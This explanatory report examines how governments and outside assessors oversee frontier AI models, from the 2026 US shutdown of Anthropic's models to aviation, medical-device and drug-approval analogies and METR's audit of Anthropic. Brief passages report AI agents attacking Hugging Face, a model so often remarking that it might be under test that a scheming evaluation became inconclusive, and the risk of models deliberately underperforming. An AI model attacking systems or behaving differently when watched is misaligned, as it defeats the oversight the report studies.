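The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to look for security risks and fix them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these terms or circumstances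 changed.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to test them. These promises go further than the executive order, and Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will.

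The government used the fourth power, stopping a system, before it had properly set up the other three. It had not published a safety standard for models to meet, and its evidence came from a private company. The federal body best placed to judge that evidence was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, but the June order had given the main role to security agencies. When CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards, its researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

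### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it.

OpenAI's own framework would have allowed a wider release. In tests on two web browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found flaws but did not build a complete working attack, so OpenAI judged it to be below the framework's Critical level. OpenAI still agreed to the request. On 26 June it opened a limited preview to 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names to the government and got feedback. In *Previewing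 GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps good tools from users and defenders.

CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the government had approved the release, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release models (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

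The official was right about the law, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that resisted. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was creating "a backdoor licensing regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the August framework voluntary in name only.

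The handling of GPT-5.6 was still better in some ways. Government experts tested the model before most people could use it, and no customer lost a service they already relied on. But the process had the same main weakness, because nobody outside it knew what GPT-5.6 had to do to pass. It also did not cover OpenAI's internal use. In the Hugging Face incident that July, some of the misbehaving agents were running on Sol.

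### State laws that require disclosure

Under California's SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above a set amount of training computation must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

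California can therefore punish a developer for breaking its own rules or hiding an incident, but the law gives the state no power to approve, block or recall a model. Even the largest fine is small compared with the roughly $3 billion that a month's delay might cost Anthropic. According to *Trust but Verify*, lawmakers chose this limited approach deliberately because they don't yet know which rules would work. The law instead makes companies produce evidence that can inform later rules.

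SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the same Carnegie report. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and kept duties much like California's, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The ban would have set a legal standard for release, although courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

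### The EU can recall a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Developers that sign the code of practice set their own limit and explain it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They also send the office a report on each new model, normally by the time of its release, but they don't have to wait for approval.

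Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue continued for a full year, 3% would be about $2 billion, enough to affect a decision about a release.

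The Commission could have acted against a model like Fable too, but only through a legal procedure that the developer could challenge in court. That would probably have been fairer but slower. A model can do a lot of damage while officials gather evidence, and a recall can't retrieve copies of published weights.

### China approves models before launch

China's government has the most power of these over a model before release. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. The developer tests its model and submits the results to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, whose local and national offices review them. The service can open to the public once the filing succeeds, and officials can later order changes or suspend it.

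China's technical standard also sets numerical thresholds. At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of test questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should decline, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

These numbers are clearer than anything in the American companies' frameworks, but they mostly measure whether a model avoids forbidden content. The standard covers discrimination and privacy as well as political speech, and a model can fail by giving a truthful answer that the government bans. Passing shows the model is aligned enough with the state's aims, which may differ from its users' aims. The tests also provide little evidence about whether an agent would deceive its developer or damage a computer system. The rules don't cover models used only inside a company or laboratory.

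| | Who sets the bar? | Who gathers evidence? | Who judges it? | Can government stop or recall a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | Developer; government sets only a secret threshold for review | Developer, and government if given access | Developer | No |
| US export controls | Government, with no published bar | No set procedure | Government | Yes, by banning foreign users |
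| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Developer | No |
| EU AI Act | Developer, within broad legal duties | Developer; AI Office can run tests | Developer first; Commission can overrule | Yes, mainly after release |
| China's filing system | Government | Developer, with official review | Government | Yes, before and after launch |

### Should approval be mandatory?

Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, argues that the United States should require frontier models to pass a review before they go on sale. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) points out that the country already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology, and that developers can walk away from a voluntary review at any time. Under Sexton's plan, either CAISI or private assessors licensed by the government would review the models.

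The Cato Institute opposes this kind of vetting. It expects an AI licensing agency to punish companies the government dislikes, much as the Food and Drug Administration could order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons. It thinks the danger is greater with AI because models produce speech.

Sexton shares the worry about political favour but replies that the White House already has a veto. Sexton argues that the government treated OpenAI and Anthropic very differently, even though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Anthropic's Fable. Fable was the stronger model, so the comparison isn't perfect, but Anthropic had been in a public fight with the Pentagon and nobody can check whether that affected its treatment. Cato largely agrees about the current system. It considers secret, informal licensing worse than a formal process, which at least has published reasons, appeals and oversight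 by Congress. It too asks Congress for a law, but one limited to significant risks.

Cato warns of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The warning also applies to the existing framework, which officials discussed mainly with large developers. Sexton wants rules light enough for smaller competitors to follow. Neither Cato nor Sexton has a full answer, because any demanding review costs a small company proportionally more, and large companies will have more staff to argue with the reviewers.

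Delay is a stronger objection to Sexton's plan. Developers release models every few months, and Sexton admits that agencies like the FDA can take years. Sexton proposes putting time limits on decisions to block a model, making them reversible, and letting defenders of critical infrastructure use new models first.

The earlier example, with a benefit to society of 10 and a harm of 10,000, helps show when a review is worth the delay. Suppose the benefit builds up evenly over a year, so a month's review loses a benefit of about 0.83, and reviewers catch half of the models that would fail. If p is the probability that a model would fail, the review prevents an expected harm of 0.5 × p × 10,000, or 5,000p. This exceeds the lost benefit when p is above about 1 in 6,000. If the reviewers also wrongly block 5% of safe models, the threshold rises to about 1 in 4,000.

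Both figures are well below the 1-in-1,000 chance of failure at which release stops making sense. A review can therefore be worthwhile even for a model that is probably safe enough to release. But if the possible harm were only 100, the same review would be worthwhile only when p was above about 2.5%. This supports compulsory review only for the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

A review also needs people who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. CAISI's budget is $15 million, about what Anthropic took in every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, called the system "vibes-based" and blamed a lack of preparation and expert hiring, according to PYMNTS. A licensing law alone would not fix this, because an agency without experts would either approve whatever companies submitted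 or block models out of caution.

The James Madison Institute argues that the government doesn't need coercive powers, because the leading developers already volunteer their models for testing by CAISI. The Fable case weakens this argument. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but this did not protect Anthropic from other officials. According to Sexton, the officials whom Amazon alerted had not been involved in those tests. Voluntary testing would also leave the public unprotected if a developer ignored a bad result.

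Secrecy is harder to resolve because both sides want reasons published, but publishing some evidence about hacking or weapons would help attackers. Sexton proposes that reviewers consult the intelligence agencies and publish as much as they can. But days after the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

### Anthropic's bill

When Anthropic took Fable offline, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After safety advocates objected to a separate part of the bill, on overriding state laws, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

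A judge would have prevented much of what went wrong in June. The government would have had to present its evidence, Anthropic could have responded, and an official's irritation with the company would have been irrelevant. Based on the public evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would almost certainly not have met the standard.

But Anthropic's bill also puts the burden of proof on the government. A model stays on the market until the government shows that it is dangerous, whereas under mandatory approval it stays off the market until the developer shows that it is safe enough. Because the developer holds most of the evidence, the government could fail to prove its case simply because it had not seen enough.

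The word "imminent" raises the standard further. A court would be very unlikely to call a 1% chance of catastrophe at some unknown date imminent, even though that is ten times society's limit in the running example. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, also refers to imminent catastrophic risk. But according to Sexton, it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model by emergency order after a licensed assessor reported such a risk.

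OpenAI's Astra shows how much the burden of proof matters. If developers had to prove their models safe, OpenAI's admission that it could not rule out the Critical level would have been enough to hold Astra back. Anthropic's bill would instead have required the government to prove a danger that OpenAI's own staff were still unsure about.

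## What happened when aircraft and medical device makers certified their own products?

A government that lacks the experts to judge a product can let the maker's own staff do part of the evaluation. This is called delegated certification, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on it for more than 50 years. Medical regulators have divided the work differently. In both fields, the company knows the most about the product and gains the most from its approval, and AI regulators would face the same problem.

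### Company employees who act for the regulator

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a "qualified private person", as the FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains. The present programme began with a 2005 rule, the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program*, which opened more kinds of approval work to more companies.

A company in the programme sets up a unit of its own employees. The company pays their salaries, but they answer to the FAA when they do the FAA's work, according to the law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*. Unit members check designs and test results against FAA rules and sign findings that the designs comply. The FAA issues the type certificate, which approves a design. The unit may issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that individual finished aircraft are safe to fly.

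The FAA formally keeps a lot of power. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), it approves the unit's procedures and can reserve findings for itself, inspect the company at any time, and end the delegation for any reason. The company must protect unit members from interference and conflicting duties.

The plan was for company staff to handle familiar, low-risk designs while government engineers concentrated on new or critical ones. In practice, the companies took on nearly everything. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites FAA data showing that four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. For the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses'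 in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, while 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA, or about 32 for each FAA official.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. It was an update of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amended certificate. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, and Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used the reading from only one.

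Boeing had a strong financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

The House committee's staff found that in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four unit members knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The staff also found that in June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might bring "a greater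 certification and training impact". A unit member also agreed to this.

In 2015 another unit member asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing kept the design. In March 2016 its managers approved a version that could move the aircraft's tail surface further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. Even Boeing's chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, later told the committee that he hadn't known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

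Democratic staff wrote this account, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But it relies heavily on Boeing's emails and test records. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, also concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

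Some unit members were competent enough to recognise the danger. They raised it with colleagues who wanted the aircraft approved, and FAA rules didn't always require them to tell the regulator. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. This is more worrying than if they had broken the rules, because following them again could have produced the same result.

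### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. MCAS had also misfired on the aircraft's previous flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had worked out which switches would stop it.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346.

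China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March, and Canada on 13 March. The United States followed a few hours after Canada. The FAA had argued that it lacked the data to justify a grounding, even though it had the closest relationship with the manufacturer and the best access to its evidence.

### Delegation after the reforms

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Since January 2022, *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*, a section of the U.S. Code available on CustomsMobile, has required the FAA to individually approve new unit members at companies that design aircraft. It also requires the FAA to assign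 its own advisers to monitor the members who sign findings at large manufacturers.

The Act allows larger fines for pressuring unit members. Boeing had earlier paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. That is less than 1% of what simulator training could have cost Boeing under the Southwest contract.

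The reforms have only partly helped. The Act required a review by an expert panel, which conducted more than 250 interviews. The resulting 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish unit members through their pay or their place in the order of layoffs. This is hard to fix while the company remains their employer. The Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reactions when the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

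The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, it had Boeing and government inspectors issue the certificates in alternate weeks. Both found similar production quality, so the FAA let Boeing resume issuing all of them from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The agency has also raised the limit on MAX production that it imposed after a panel flew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

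Boeing's staff knew about the comparison and had good reason to be careful. The comparison also covered only whether finished aircraft matched an approved design, while the fault in MCAS was in the design itself. The FAA now does more of the design review. It approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the 737 MAX, on 3 August 2026 after almost a decade. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed much of the new and safety-critical work. Some of the delay came from technical problems, such as an engine anti-ice system that had to be redesigned, but even a review a tenth as long would take longer than most AI models last.

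### Europe's private assessors and the PIP implants

In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies assess most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. Governments authorise and supervise them, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. Several US bills would license private assessors for AI in a similar way.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) exposed the weakness of this arrangement. For years it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system. TÜV's auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP hid the evidence before each visit. The auditors never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported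 unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, 300,000 to 400,000 women in about 65 countries had received PIP implants.

A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison. TÜV's duties were harder to settle. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs of a problem. French courts later found TÜV negligent.

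The EU's newer rules have applied since 2021. Notified bodies must visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples, and authorities supervise the bodies more closely. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once and must disclose any earlier refusal. Without the disclosure rule, a company could keep applying until it found the most lenient assessor. But too few notified bodies had the capacity to reassess older devices under the new rules, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 or 2028.

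### US clearance by similarity

Most medium-risk devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, often without a clinical trial. The new device can then serve as the comparison for a later one.

Small differences can add up along such a chain. A device that is 5% riskier than its predecessor might look equivalent to it, but after ten such steps the newest device is about 63% riskier than the original (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

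The FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, in 2005. Researchers traced its ancestry through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades, including some that surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often. Metal particles from the joint damaged the surrounding tissue in many patients. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one. Roughly one in eight of these hips needed replacing within five years.

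In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, concluded that clearing a device based on its similarity to an existing one could not establish that the device was safe and effective, and recommended replacing the system. The FDA kept the system but has required full approval for metal-on-metal total hip implants since 2016.

Google similarly skips the full assessment for new versions that are not meaningfully more capable. Small changes could add up to a large, untested one unless someone compares each version with the last one Google fully tested. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biological risk avoids this problem.

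### Drug approval as a model

Drug companies also gather the evidence on their own products, but the FDA controls the process much more closely. Before testing a new drug on people, a company sends the FDA its plan, and the agency has 30 days to block the testing. The company usually begins with a small group and ends with large trials that randomly assign patients to the drug or an alternative. It specifies in advance what will count as success. The FDA's reviewers then receive data on individual patients, which they can analyse themselves, and inspectors can visit the trial sites.

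The company also has to prove its case. Until 1962, a drug could go on sale in the United States unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold in many other countries, turned out to have caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept it off the US market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. In 1962, Congress required companies to show that a drug works and get FDA approval before selling it. Anthropic's bill is closer to the earlier system because it puts the burden of proof on the government.

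Even this system misses dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it before Merck withdrew it in 2004, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order further studies after approval.

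Deadlines may make such mistakes more likely. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency tries to finish its reviews by target dates. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Any AI review with a strict time limit carries the same risk.

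| | Who gathers the evidence? | Who judges it? | Who pays the judge? | People affected by the failure described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA delegation | Manufacturer | Mostly the manufacturer's unit; FAA approves the design | Manufacturer pays the unit | 346 killed |
| EU notified bodies | Manufacturer | Private body | Manufacturer, which also chooses it | 300,000–400,000 given PIP implants |
| US device clearance | Manufacturer | FDA, by comparison with an older device | Taxpayers and industry fees | About 93,000 given ASR hips |
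| US drug approval | Manufacturer | FDA, from trial data | Taxpayers and industry fees | About 20 million took Vioxx |

Readers can't rank the systems by the last column, because it mostly reflects how widely people used each product, and most of those who took Vioxx or received an implant came to no serious harm. Manufacturers gather the evidence in all four systems, so that alone can't explain the failures. It matters more whether whoever judges the evidence depends on the manufacturer, and whether they can see the underlying data.

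### Flying became very safe under delegation

The airline industry's record is the best argument for letting manufacturers certify their own work. In 2018 the FAA reported that US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Between 2010 and 2018, one passenger died in an accident on a US airline, while US airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year. The FAA delegated certification work to manufacturers throughout this period, and other countries' regulators delegate too. Government engineers would struggle to know an aircraft as well as the people who designed it.

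The safety record covers only US airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also deserve some of the credit. The House committee argues that past success made Boeing and the FAA complacent. Still, the record shows that delegated certification can coexist with a very high level of safety, at least under the conditions in which airlines operate.

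Independent accident investigation is one of those conditions. After a crash, official investigators recover the flight recorders, work out the cause and publish it, so every airline can learn from it. AI has no equivalent. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI investigated the attack itself and wrote the main account of it. Developers can log everything a model does on their own computers, so a law could create independent investigators with access to those logs. This would not work for open-weight models, because people can run them without keeping any record.

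People can also measure failure rates in aviation. About 390 MAX aircraft were in service by March 2019. Even if all of them had flown day and night for two years, they would have flown fewer than 7 million hours. If the aircraft had met the FAA's standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, the chance of even one such failure in that time would have been below 1%. There had been two, so the aircraft clearly had not met the standard. Common AI faults, such as flattery, can be measured in the same way, but rare catastrophic ones cannot, because there is no long record to count from and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

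Aircraft designs change slowly, which gives engineers decades of experience with most parts. The MAX was the twelfth variant of the original 737, and the danger came from one of its few new parts. The auditors found that the FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover new technology in old designs, and their recommendation to update the rule is still open. AI developers change far more at once. A new round of training can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended, so good results from an earlier version are weaker evidence than a good record for an aircraft part.

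Manufacturers also pay when an aircraft crashes. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA, and it lost far more through compensation and cancelled orders. These costs didn't prevent the crashes, but they give every manufacturer a reason to prevent future ones. AI developers can also be sued, but harm is often hard to trace to a particular model, and a large enough catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

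Finally, regulators can ground an aircraft. The MAX stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. The Fable shutdown showed that regulators can take an AI system out of service too, though not one with open weights.

Delegation therefore suits some parts of AI approval better than others. A developer's staff could reasonably certify how often a filter blocks dangerous requests, since a regulator could repeat the measurement on a sample, much as the FAA did in alternate weeks. A claim that a new model has no hidden harmful tendencies is more like MCAS in 2016, because it is new, critical and hard for outsiders to check. Under the FAA's original plan, the government would have made that kind of judgement itself.

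## How independent are outside assessors, and what can they see?

Governments without enough experts and developers that want their results confirmed can ask an outside assessor to examine a model. Early assessors had little authority. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did not "audit" GPT-4 or Claude when it first tested them. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs.

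By October 2026, six METR researchers had company laptops and office space at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). They can see far more than before, but Anthropic decides whether they stay.

### Who the assessors are

| Assessor | Who pays it? | Example of access | Time allowed | Who controls the report? |
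|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, the UK government and an EU contract | Internal data and staff at Anthropic | 11 weeks | METR, but Anthropic could redact it |
| Apollo Research | Grants and commercial work | Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 | Under two weeks before release | Anthropic published a summary |
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | Fable's safeguards before launch | Set by agreement | Set by agreement |
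| CAISI | US taxpayers | GPT-5.6 before its public release | A 13-day preview | CAISI, under other officials |
| Private audit firms | Usually the company they assess | Set by contract | Set by contract | Set by contract |

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses the companies' models heavily without paying for them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges points out that this free use is worth a lot of money, that METR has only about 35 employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

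The point about withdrawal seems the most serious, because METR can look for another donor if one leaves, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's data.

On 24 January 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo saw no glaring misalignment. But comments about possibly being in a test appeared so often in the model's output that Apollo thought the test results would mean little. Better experiments would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one on 5 February.

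Government institutes don't need developers' money, but they do need developers' cooperation when testing is voluntary, and they answer to politicians. Private audit firms have long experience of checking companies' internal controls, but their clients usually choose and pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Joint Commitment commits developers to using an outside auditor or evaluator without defining independence. A developer could hire a firm to judge controls that the same firm had helped design, and still keep its promise. The text does leave this gap, though Desai's company sells this kind of assessment and might gain from stricter standards.

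### Four levels of assurance

Few assessors get as much access as METR. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most had only the access ordinary customers had. Developers' reports sometimes did not name the outsiders who had tested a model. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell a quick test from a deep investigation.

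| Level | Duration | What the assessor gets | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, and some internal documents | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training records, computing records, and interviews across the company | Expected in 2026, with investment |
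| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and decisions | Not yet |

At higher levels, the assessor relies less on the developer's word. At AAL-1, the assessor runs its own tests but mostly accepts the developer's account of how it trained the model. At AAL-2, the assessor also repeats some of the developer's tests, looks for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, and asks staff how decisions are really made. Assessments at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but will often miss the kind of deliberate deception PIP used to fool its auditors. AAL-4 is meant to catch a company that is lying.

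An assessor can also judge one model accurately but misjudge the company, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". In July 2026, someone testing ChatGPT could have written an accurate, favourable report on it and learned nothing about Internal Model 1, the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that assessors examine whole companies, including their internal models, computing hardware and decision-making.

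The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. Several of its many co-authors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that might carry out these audits, so they have an interest in more auditing. But the paper also calls for an official body to supervise auditors and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers.

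### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of one person's time. METR held about 15 interviews and saw data on training, computing power, staffing and the use of AI inside Anthropic.

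They also saw how unreleased models had scored on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither requested nor received access to those models. The study was long enough for AAL-2 and included the interviews that level calls for, but not the hands-on testing.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, and were confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused it.

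Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not about how to do the analysis. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got a ratio of 1.4.

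These public figures can't show whether progress has doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

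Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, because a published guide to faster AI research would make the race worse. But the information is also very valuable to Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell how much the redactions protect the public and how much they protect the company's lead. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress should demand the full report, which would let someone other than Anthropic and METR see the evidence without making it public.

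METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### The two versions of the risk report

METR had found fault with Anthropic's reasoning before, in a May 2026 review of the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of a small sample of staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it.

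The disagreement over the August risk report mattered more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress.

Anthropic wrote in the public version of the report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speed-up of more than 2 was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

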